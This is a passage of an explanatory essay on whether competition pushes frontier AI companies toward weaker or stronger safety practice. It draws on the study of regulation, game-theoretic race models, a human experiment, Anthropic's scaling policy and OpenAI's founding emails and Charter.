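# Race to the bottom or race to the top: how competition affects safety practice at frontier AI companies

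## The two claims and what would count as evidence

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known American examples. They compete for customers, researchers, investment and computing power, and each closely follows the others' releases and precautions.

People who study frontier AI companies give two accounts of how competition affects safety. In a race to the bottom, each company lowers its safety effort because its rivals do or might, until all of them are less safe than they would have chosen to be if they had decided together. In a race to the top, one company's better safety practice leads rivals to adopt it, through recruits, customers, reputation or published methods.

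### Safety frameworks and system cards

Much of the argument concerns safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on how they test models for severe risks and how they will respond to any they find. Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish one, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The idea came from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group.

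A framework of this kind sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards. It requires periodic tests of whether a model has reached a threshold and lists the safeguards needed if it has, such as protection against theft of the model. It may also include a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing a model if the required safeguards are not ready.

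*Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023), which Anthropic's chief executive addressed to governments in November 2023, describe how the company sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories. A model would reach level 3 once it gave real operational help, beyond what existing tools offered, to someone attempting a catastrophic attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic would then have to guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so well that no non-state group could steal them and a state would need considerable effort. It would also have to ensure that the version on sale never gave out the dangerous information, even when world experts in the field worked with AI engineers to extract it. Amodei said that this would take research breakthroughs. Until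 the safeguards were in place, Anthropic would neither deploy the model nor train a more powerful one.

Anthropic has since loosened that original policy. The headline of AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* gives competition as the reason. The cases have to settle whether headlines like that are right.

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 policy already listed model cards as ordinary good practice for the models of that time, along with strong security and red-teaming by outsiders (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The developer writes both the framework, which sets out what it has promised, and the system card, which is usually the best record outsiders have of what it then did.

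### The phrases in the study of regulation

The phrases "race to the bottom" and "race to the top" both come from arguments about governments. An American company may incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and that state's law then governs relations between its managers and shareholders. States charge fees for incorporation. *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (Romano 2014) reports that Delaware, the most successful of them, drew an average of 17% of its tax revenue from incorporations between 1966 and 2000. By 1904, critics were complaining that states were loosening their rules to win this business, and in 1933 Justice Louis Brandeis of the Supreme Court called it a race "not of diligence but of laxity". In 1974 the law professor William Cary argued that states compete to please managers at the expense of shareholders, because managers choose where a company incorporates.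 He called this a "race for the bottom", and the name lasted.

Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that a company incorporated under a law that was bad for shareholders would pay more for capital and its share price would fall. A buyer might then take it over and dismiss the managers. Managers who wanted to keep their jobs would therefore choose a law that served shareholders, and the states would race to the top.

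Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, pointed out that Cary and Winter agreed the rules had become looser but disagreed about whether looser rules were worse. Swire proposed naming a race's direction, toward laxity or strictness, separately from whether its result is desirable or undesirable. The same distinction is needed for AI companies, because a developer that drops a safety test may have skimped on safety, or it may have dropped a test that no longer provided useful information.

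The idea that competition can tighten rules comes mainly from the political scientist David Vogel, whose book *Trading Up* appeared in 1995. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan 2002) sets out what Vogel called the California effect. When a large, rich market has strict product standards, foreign firms must meet them to sell there. Once those firms have paid for the redesign, they would rather make one product for every market, and a strict standard at home would also burden domestic rivals that have not adapted. So they lobby their own governments to adopt it. German carmakers behaved roughly like this in the 1980s. They already built cars to American emission limits, and their position strengthened their government's support for tighter limits across the European Community.

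Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*, studied car emission standards in a large sample of developing countries and found that those exporting cars and parts to strict markets had stricter rules. The evidence is weaker among American states. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, looked at what states' industries spent on reducing pollution from 1977 to 1994 and found that California played at best a minor role. Swire thought that Vogel's argument held for only a small subset of environmental laws.

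The idea is also hard to carry over to AI companies because Vogel's mechanism begins with a law, and a carmaker that ignores the law loses the market. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, adds that the regulator must be able and willing to enforce strict rules, and that firms must find it impractical to make a laxer version for other places. A careful AI company cannot shut its rivals out of a market. A rival that ignores its example may lose some recruits, customers or standing, or nothing at all. The record of strict product laws is therefore weak evidence that companies will voluntarily copy each other.

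### How the phrases entered AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied the downward argument to AI. It describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each able to get ahead by skimping on precautions. If the race lasts for some time, each team keeps trimming its precautions in response to the others until no team gains by trimming further. The report calls this a race to the bottom and warns that it might stop at a very dangerous point. It bases this conclusion on a mathematical model with assumed payoffs and includes no observations of companies, so it shows only what could happen under those assumptions.

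Six years later, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), by three researchers at OpenAI, applied the argument more directly to business. It described safety as a collective action problem in which all the companies would be better off if they all kept up their investment in safety, yet each expects to do better by cutting its own. A price war has the same structure but benefits the public, whereas cuts to safety hurt the public because much of the harm from an unsafe system falls on people who are neither its makers nor its customers.

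Askell and her co-authors attached conditions that later users of the phrase often leave out. Being first has to bring a large advantage, and they acknowledged research suggesting that companies that enter a market late often do better. People outside the company also have to bear most of the harm from its failures. Drug companies gain from speed too, but regulation, liability and market forces penalize them for unsafe products, which keeps the lowest level of safety in such industries acceptable to the public. Where those forces are strong, the theory predicts no race to the bottom on safety.

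In AI, the upward claim comes mainly from Anthropic. Its *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) warned that competitive races could lead companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems, and announced a plan for public commitments that would tie further development to safety standards. By the November summit, Amodei hoped for a "race to the top" in which companies and countries improved on each other's frameworks. He presented the frameworks as prototypes for regulation and did not claim that they could replace it.

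Three years later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) widened the meaning of "race to the top" to include safety techniques that others adopt once a company publishes them, practices that attract talent and so press rivals to match them, and risk analyses that improve public oversight. He rejected a common reading of the phrase, that it means hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He also called the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and offered the race to the top as a counterweight, so his position is compatible with most of what Askell and her co-authors wrote. It remains unclear how strong each of these pressures is and which practices it affects.

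### Claims that could turn out false

The boldest upward claim is that Anthropic's existence has made the whole industry less risky than it would otherwise be. The boldest downward claim is that all developers would be more careful without competition. Neither claim can be tested directly, because nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic or without competition.

Air quality improved in major cities of China, Brazil, Mexico and the United States during decades of growing trade, which counts against a simple race to the bottom in environmental standards. But Vogel and Kagan noted that governments might have set even stricter rules if they hadn't feared becoming less competitive, and that it is hard to specify how much stricter. Similarly, safety spending at AI companies could rise even while competition keeps it lower than it would otherwise be.

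Narrower claims, about one practice at one company, are easier to test. A race to the bottom has occurred if a developer weakened a practice it had followed or promised because a rival went without it, or seemed likely to, and would have kept it if its rivals had too. The claim is false if the developer keeps the practice while rivals skip it, or if it would have made the same cut without competitors. A race to the top has occurred if a developer adopted or strengthened a practice because a rival's example showed that it was feasible or beneficial. That claim is false if rivals do not follow the example, copy only the wording, or would have made the change anyway. Both claims can be false of the same event. For example, if a law required every developer to publish a framework, they would do so without a race in either direction.

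Five questions help to tell these possibilities apart.

1. Did the practice change? A new document is not yet a new practice, since a company can publish a framework and go on testing as before. The environmental record gives reason for suspicion here: Perkins and Neumayer cite a growing body of studies in which voluntary codes made little or no difference to the performance of the firms that signed them. The caution applies to cuts as well, because a deleted promise may concern something the company never did.

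2. Did it change after a rival's move? Copying requires this order of events. For a race to the bottom the order is less telling, because a company can lower its guard in expectation of what rivals will do, as Askell and her co-authors observed. In such a case the dates may show nothing, and the company's stated reasons, its internal records or the wording of its policy have to carry more of the weight.

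3. Did it cost the company anything? Amodei reported spending 10 to 20% of his own time for three months on the first RSP, and a co-founder spent half of his or hers. That is a real cost, though a small one beside a model that ships months late. A cheap practice can spread like a fashion, so its spread is weak evidence of a strong upward pull. With a cut, the thing to look for is what the developer saved. If it saved neither time nor money, competition is a poor explanation. Costs can also mislead, since the German carmakers stood to gain from a strict rule that hurt their rivals more.

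4. Can outsiders see it? Customers can hardly judge how safe an AI system is, and a practice that nobody outside can observe wins a company neither customers nor recruits. Visibility is therefore a condition for the race to the top to work at all, as well as a check on the evidence. Anyone can count the pages of a system card. The number of days a team had for its tests usually comes out only if the company or a member of its staff discloses it.

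5. Could a government, an incident or a technical advance explain the change instead? Vogel and Kagan list several reasons why countries end up with similar rules without any economic pressure, among them imitation by officials, networks of experts and international agreements. AI companies have their equivalents. One alarming incident can move every developer in the same month, and a new technique can make a safeguard cheap for all of them at once.

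Competition may improve some safety practices at a company and weaken others. Competition for recruits and reputation affects the practices that recruits and the public can see, while pressure to release quickly affects any practice that takes time. A developer could follow one rival's example by publishing longer system cards each year, but give its testers fewer days to do the work behind them because another rival was about to launch. A single safety score for the company would hide both changes.

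## How competition could lower or raise safety: models and an experiment

### How much safety a leader can afford

Armstrong and colleagues based their 2013 warning on a short calculation about how careful a leading team can be when a rival is close behind. Each team in their model has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, is how much the team minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

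Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. When the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team has two options.

- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the second team values that success at 1 − *e*, so it expects *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, which makes up for its lower capability. It then expects almost *s* − *D*.

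The second team gains by overtaking if *s* − *D* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader therefore keeps its safety no higher than *D*/*e*, because otherwise the second team would cut its precautions and win. Going lower would add risk without improving the leader's position. If *D*/*e* is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe, as it would choose to be without rivals.

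With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.2 and the race has an 80% chance of ending in disaster. With the same lead and enmity of 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50%. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the second team would expect 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 from letting the leader win and almost 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 from overtaking, so it would overtake. At 0.5, both options are worth 0.3 and the second team gains nothing by overtaking. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the leader's safety, lead divided by enmity (*D*/*e*) with a maximum of 1, though they show little of the working.

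They also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill affects the result more than skimping on precautions does. The risk depends on what the teams know. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level, *s*, of μ/(*en*), again with a maximum of 1. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. The same cut adds ε of risk in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when the added risk cancels the gain.

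For μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance of how close the race is lowers the risk, because a team that cuts safety without knowing this will probably not change who wins. A leader that knows its rival is just behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. Adding teams usually raises the risk, since it makes a close second more likely. However, extra teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because then only weak teams take risks, and they seldom win in a large field.

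The finding about information would be a reason not to publish capability test results, but it depends on each team choosing its level of safety once, in a race with a single finish line. Askell and colleagues pointed out that AI development may instead be a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead and there is no final winner. Companies in such a race can watch and respond to each other, so information may make them more careful.

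### Slowing down when a rival can respond

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race of this longer kind. They wrote in September 2026, soon after Amodei called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. They asked when two firms that care only about profit would pace themselves without a government's help.

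Each firm in the model chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster, which would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β, so each firm's profits grow at α − β when both advance together at full speed.

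The simplest version has a constant hazard, λ, which is the rate at which disaster arrives while capability is above the threshold. Take two firms that start level with each other and exactly at the threshold. If both race, profits grow at α − β and both face the hazard. If both pace, they advance at speed *g*, profits grow at only *g*(α − β), and they face no hazard at all. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

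λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β),

that is, when the hazard is at least as large as the growth the firms give up.

A firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens has a harder choice. Slowing down costs it (1 − *g*)α of growth, because its rival does not slow down in return. It will do so only if the hazard is greater than that amount. The two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its own plan, and permanent pacing is not.
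- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

For α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A hazard of 0.5 means a 39% chance of disaster in the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. At a hazard of 0.3 the firms race, at 0.7 they may race or keep to the threshold, and at 1.2 permanent racing is no longer stable. If faster safety research raises *g* to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms that keep to the threshold then give up much less growth.

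In the middle region both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. Each has to expect the other to respond. They can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once either stops. A firm that starts with a lead has to let its rival catch up before the two can pace together. If capability is already far above the threshold, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave it exposed to the hazard in the meantime. Firms that could have paced early may therefore lose the chance if they delay.

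The threat works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. AI companies use models internally before releasing them, and Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed lag between development and release. A firm can then race in secret for the length of the lag and keep its lead when its rival finds out. In the middle region, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. With the hazard of 0.7 and discount rate of 3 above (which the paper uses in several examples), the longest lag that allows pacing is about 0.2 units of time. A firm that cheated for that long would gain a lead of about 0.1 units of capability, and its profits would then be about 22% higher than if it had kept pacing. If the hazard is below the first cutoff, firms can't sustain pacing however short the lag, and if it is above the second, they can pace at any lag.

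This gives companies a reason to accept an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with employee-like access. If the evaluator reports on unreleased models, the lag shrinks. It also reverses Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion about information, because knowledge of a rival's progress now makes the threat to race believable.

Firms in the model cannot speed up by skimping on safety work, because the threshold rises at the same rate whatever they choose. The results therefore apply to the pace of development, not to how long a company spends on testing. The firms also agree about the hazard, while real companies disagree. In the example, a company that thought the hazard was below 0.5 would race even if its rival put it at 2. Askell and colleagues also worried in 2019 that a company that sees little danger expects to lose little by cutting corners, and that more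 cautious companies have less reason to trust it.

### How much racing adds to speed

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) tries to quantify the difference between a race and a common rule. Three companies each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing companies get through it in 18 months. If one rule set the same share for all three, at the level that best served their joint interests, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

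Gan assumed the 18 months and the 75%, taking both from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then adjusted how strongly speed affects a company's chance of winning until the companies in the model chose to race at the assumed pace. The 69 months follow from those assumptions and several others. If the race took less than about 13 months, or carried a risk below about 12%, no adjustment would reproduce the assumed pace. The estimate is best read as an illustration of how large the effect of racing could be in one alarming scenario.

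The model is more useful for separating two reasons to race: companies compete for a commercial prize, and each counts only its own share of the harm that its speed might cause. At the racing pace, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard (the hazard added up over the whole period) by 0.083. Companies in the model discount the future by only 0.25% a month. Each of the three companies counts a third of the hazard, which triples the effect of this discounting. Even then, it would justify forgoing a reduction of only 0.0075 a month, so competition for the prize must explain the rest of the reduction that companies forgo.

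The share of the extra risk attributed to the contest depends on how it is calculated. If Gan removes the contest first and the neglected harm second, the contest accounts for over 90% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. The average over both orders is 65%. When the assumed risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, these figures fall to 69% and 44%. The contest adds risk in every version, but none of these percentages is precise enough to apply to real companies.

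In Gan's model, when one company slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit. More safety work is also a poor substitute for more time in the model. If every company raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power while the race continued, the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

Gan also finds that companies would slow to the pace of the common rule if all of them published their capability findings at once, since they would then share a single frontier and gain nothing by hurrying. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, teams of equal capability take no precautions at all when everyone's capability is public, because they can still win by skimping on safety. Gan acknowledges that real disclosures are late and incomplete, and that they also reach foreign rivals.

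*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of competitors affects safety. In the model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster when it does. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but it raises the risk of disaster on one side of that critical size and lowers it on the other.

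Armstrong et al. and Gan also find that, with some exceptions, more competitors mean more danger. This is a problem for the argument behind the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, that a careful newcomer is better than leaving the field to others. The newcomer adds a competitor, so it has to improve the others' behaviour enough to offset the added danger.

### An experiment with pairs of players

The models assume that people respond to incentives as the equations describe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) put people in such a race to observe their choices. The study recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs.

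Each participant played a company in a technological race and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediate points. Against a Safe rival, it earned 2.4 points, compared with 1 for Safe, and against an Unsafe rival it earned 2, compared with 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

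The researchers had registered their main predictions before collecting data, and the results did not support them. They expected players facing a maximum risk of 90% to be more careful than players facing 60%, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected players' taste for risk, measured with a separate gamble, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not. Players facing a maximum risk of 10%, a group the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference from the other groups (about a third of a standard deviation).

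The claim in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers ran after seeing these results. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each additional step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third (a coefficient of −0.296 per step ahead, *p* = 0.048). If the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice, the effect shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer statistically significant. In a simpler analysis that does not separate cases by the players' previous moves, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that falling behind makes people less careful, and the title overstates that evidence.

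The rival's last move was a better predictor. Among players who had just chosen Safe, those whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002). The result is weaker in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline (coefficient 0.282, *p* = 0.057). Some of the apparent imitation may come from pairs that settled into a habit early on.

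The game can show that matching a rival's conduct is a plausible human response when each side sees what the other has just done. Players matched safe choices as well as risky ones, since they were more likely to choose Safe when their rival had done so. But every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether competition made anyone less careful than they would have been alone. The game also differed from the AI industry in several ways. The setback hit the player who had taken the risk, whereas the usual worry about AI is that much of the harm would fall on other people. The players had no employees who might resign, no customers and no regulator, and they had two minutes for each decision and a few pounds at stake. Because of these differences, the size of the effect does not indicate how strongly one AI company would respond to another.

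### How a good practice could spread

In the models above, companies have many reasons to cut safety and few rewards for being more careful than their rivals. Amodei argues that such rewards exist, and describes the race to the top as using "market-like forces" to spread responsible practices. His account has four channels.

The one he describes in most detail is recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, he writes, and many joined because of a particular practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided the matter. Almost without fail, he reports, the other companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this. The process has four steps:

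1. A company adopts a practice and makes it known.
2. Some candidates choose that company because of it.
3. The rivals learn why they lost those candidates.
4. The rivals adopt the practice because losing more people would cost them more than the practice does.

It can fail at any step. Candidates may never hear of the practice, or may care more about pay and interesting work. A rival that learns why it lost someone can offer the next candidate more money instead of changing its practices. Amodei does not name the practices or the companies, and a company that becomes interested in a practice may not adopt it. He also has an obvious stake in the story. His account is useful for identifying a mechanism that other evidence could confirm, such as a rival adopting a practice soon after losing researchers over it.

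Amodei says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Askell and colleagues explain that buyers who can judge a product's safety will pay less for a dangerous one or avoid it, and that selling one damages a company's reputation. This gives companies good reason to prevent failures that hurt their customers, such as leaks of customer data. The incentive fails when buyers cannot judge the product, and businesses that buy access to a large AI model usually cannot. Buyers could wait to see which products fail, but that helps little if a single failure could be catastrophic.

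When a company publishes a better method for controlling its models, its rivals don't have to invent it themselves. They may adopt it simply because it works, even without pressure to do so. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, shared safety research raises *g*, the speed of the safety threshold. In the example above, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 cut the hazard needed for pacing to be an equilibrium from 0.5 to 0.1. A published technique can still go unused if it makes a model slower, more expensive to run or less helpful, because a rival that left it out would have a more attractive product.

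The fourth channel is better-informed public oversight. A company that publishes a detailed analysis of its models' risks helps officials and voters judge what all companies should do. Askell and colleagues warned that regulators who cannot assess a system's risk may be too strict or too lenient. This channel could work even if no rival wanted to copy the company, because a government can make one company's practice a rule for all. But the company's candid report may attract criticism that a more secretive rival avoids.

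Amodei acknowledges that all four channels share a drawback. A company does more to raise its rivals' safety standards when it is in the lead, but leading also speeds up the whole field. The model of Armstrong and colleagues suggests that a careful company can also do harm by drawing almost level with the leader, because this shrinks *D* and so reduces how much safety the front-runner can maintain without losing its lead. To do more good than harm, the careful company must either lower the enmity between companies or reduce how much safety work slows development, and publishing its safety techniques is the clearest way to do the second.

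### Where each pull should be strongest

Upward copying should work best for practices that outsiders can see and that benefit the people whose choices matter to the company, mainly recruits and buyers. It should work worst for hidden, expensive practices that mostly protect third parties. The table applies this reasoning to some typical practices.

| Practice | Who can see it | Who gains most | Main cost | Expected pull |
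|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework or system card | Anyone | The public, officials and recruits | Staff time | Up |
| Keeping customers' data secure | Customers, mostly after a failure | Customers | Engineering work | Up |
| Using a published technique that leaves the product just as good | Other developers, in part | Users and developers | Small | Up |
| Testing for several extra weeks before release | The company's own staff | Mostly outsiders | Delay | Down |
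| Holding back a finished model | Anyone, if the company announces it | Mostly outsiders | Lost sales | Down, unless a disaster would also ruin the company |

Employees see much that customers do not. A researcher who thinks a test was rushed can object, resign or tell a future employer. Askell and colleagues noted that staff at technology companies had already shown that they cared about the social effects of their work, and warned that treating companies as pure profit-seekers describes the worst case. The need to recruit and keep staff may therefore protect some practices that customers would never notice, but it is unlikely to do so when employees own shares in the company and would also lose money from a delay.

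Rivals may also copy only the part of a practice that outsiders can see. If a rival published an equally long system card but did less testing, customers would have no way to tell which company had been more careful.

### When companies would cooperate

A costly practice that mainly protects outsiders can still survive if companies expect one another to keep it up. Askell and colleagues worked out when such cooperation is rational. Suppose two companies can each be careful or cut corners. A company receives *a* if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone cuts corners, and *d* if both cut corners. If it believes that the other will be careful with probability *p*, it should be careful when

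*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

From this they derived five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- High trust: the company is more confident that the other will be careful, so *p* is high.
- Shared upside: both gain a lot if both are careful, so *a* is high.
- Low exposure: a company that is careful alone does not lose much, so *b* is not too low.
- Low advantage: a company gains little by cutting corners while the other is careful, so *c* is low.
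- Shared downside: both suffer if both cut corners, so *d* is low.

If *a* = 4, *b* = 0, *c* = 5 and *d* = 2, both companies would be better off if both were careful, but each does better by cutting corners whatever it expects the other to do, so trust doesn't help. If a fine or the loss of customers reduces the gain from being the only one to cut corners, so that *c* falls from 5 to 3, a company does better by being careful when it thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is more than two-thirds. If recruits also reward a company for being the only careful one, so that *b* rises from 0 to 1, that threshold falls to one-half. The channels that Amodei describes can therefore matter even when they are too weak to make being careful the better choice whatever a rival does, because they reduce the amount of trust that companies need.

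Cooperation is harder when two companies are almost level, because each has more to gain by cutting corners and less reason to trust the other. Facing the same choice many times helps, since each company can build trust early and respond to a breach later. Askell and colleagues thought this advantage might disappear if AI progressed very fast, because one round could then settle the outcome. Companies can respond to a breach only if they notice it, and an agreement to be careful is hard to check when nobody has defined how much testing is enough.

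Other industries have tried to solve the problem by regulating themselves, with uneven results. American chemical companies set up the Responsible Care programme, and nuclear power station operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. Askell and colleagues report that observers generally regard the nuclear institute as more successful. They suggest this is probably because it has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that can monitor the institute's programme and punish operators who fall short.

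## "Someone else will build it": the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic

If adding a competitor makes a race more dangerous, people who worry about AI need a strong reason to join. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic gave much the same reason. They argued that powerful AI was coming whether or not they took part, so it was better for careful people to be among those building it.

### OpenAI and Google

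On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman wrote that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit structure through which the technology would belong to the world. Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation. The exchange appears in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, published by Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that publishes emails from court records.

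These emails became public because Musk later sued Altman and OpenAI. In May 2026 a jury rejected his claims because he had filed them too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). According to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), the jurors did not rule on the merits, so the verdict does not settle whether OpenAI kept to its founding purpose. The emails are still good evidence of what the founders told each other before they had a public position to defend.

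Altman promised that the new organisation would be careful. In June 2015 he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and in November he planned a bylaw requiring board approval before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. He also mentioned a letter calling for regulation, but proposed releasing it only once the project was under way. These messages are in *OpenAI email archives*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong.

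The founders feared Google's power at least as much as its carelessness. Google owned DeepMind, the London AI company led by Demis Hassabis. In September 2017 two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his worry that Hassabis might create one, and added that Musk's demand for control of OpenAI carried the same danger. OPB reports that Altman gave a similar reason for starting the company at the trial, saying the founders did not think any one person should control AGI. A second builder may help prevent that, even if it makes an accident more likely.

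OpenAI was competing with Google before it had built anything. Musk thought $100 million in funding would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, so he proposed announcing $1 billion. On the day of the launch, Altman told him that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers". OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 the next day. Altman also reported that the staff felt DeepMind lacked the advantage of doing the right thing. The mission evidently helped with recruitment, as the theory of a race to the top predicts, but both companies also competed on pay.

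By 2017 the founders wanted OpenAI to lead the field. OpenAI (2024) published emails from that year in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a reply to Musk's lawsuit. In July Sutskever wrote that "to be in the business of building safe AGI", the company needed to have the best AI results every year, expand from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage". Later that month Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 as a possible further reason to change course. Brockman agreed, and wrote that OpenAI should remain a research non-profit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company working on AI research and hardware in 2018, and later turn into a government project. The founders now had a second rival to cite, and they again concluded that OpenAI should move faster.

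### The promise to stop competing

In its Charter, published in April 2018 (Willison, 2026), OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for adequate precautions. OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would be settled case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

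This promise addressed the main danger of entering the race, because OpenAI would stop competing when competition mattered most. However, OpenAI kept the right to decide which projects were value-aligned and how close they were to building AGI. The Charter also committed the company to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. OpenAI would therefore try to be one of the leaders until the promise took effect.

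OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause as one way the company had tied its incentives to a good outcome. Altman (2026) did not repeat the promise in *Our principles*. He expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could include slowing down, but he did not say what would trigger it or commit OpenAI to helping a rival finish first. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company has not openly withdrawn the promise.

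### Anthropic's bet

The researchers who left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 had helped to create the situation they were worried about. Anthropic wrote in its *Core views* that members of its founding team developed scaling laws in 2019, which showed that AI improves predictably with larger models and more data. The same team led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model.

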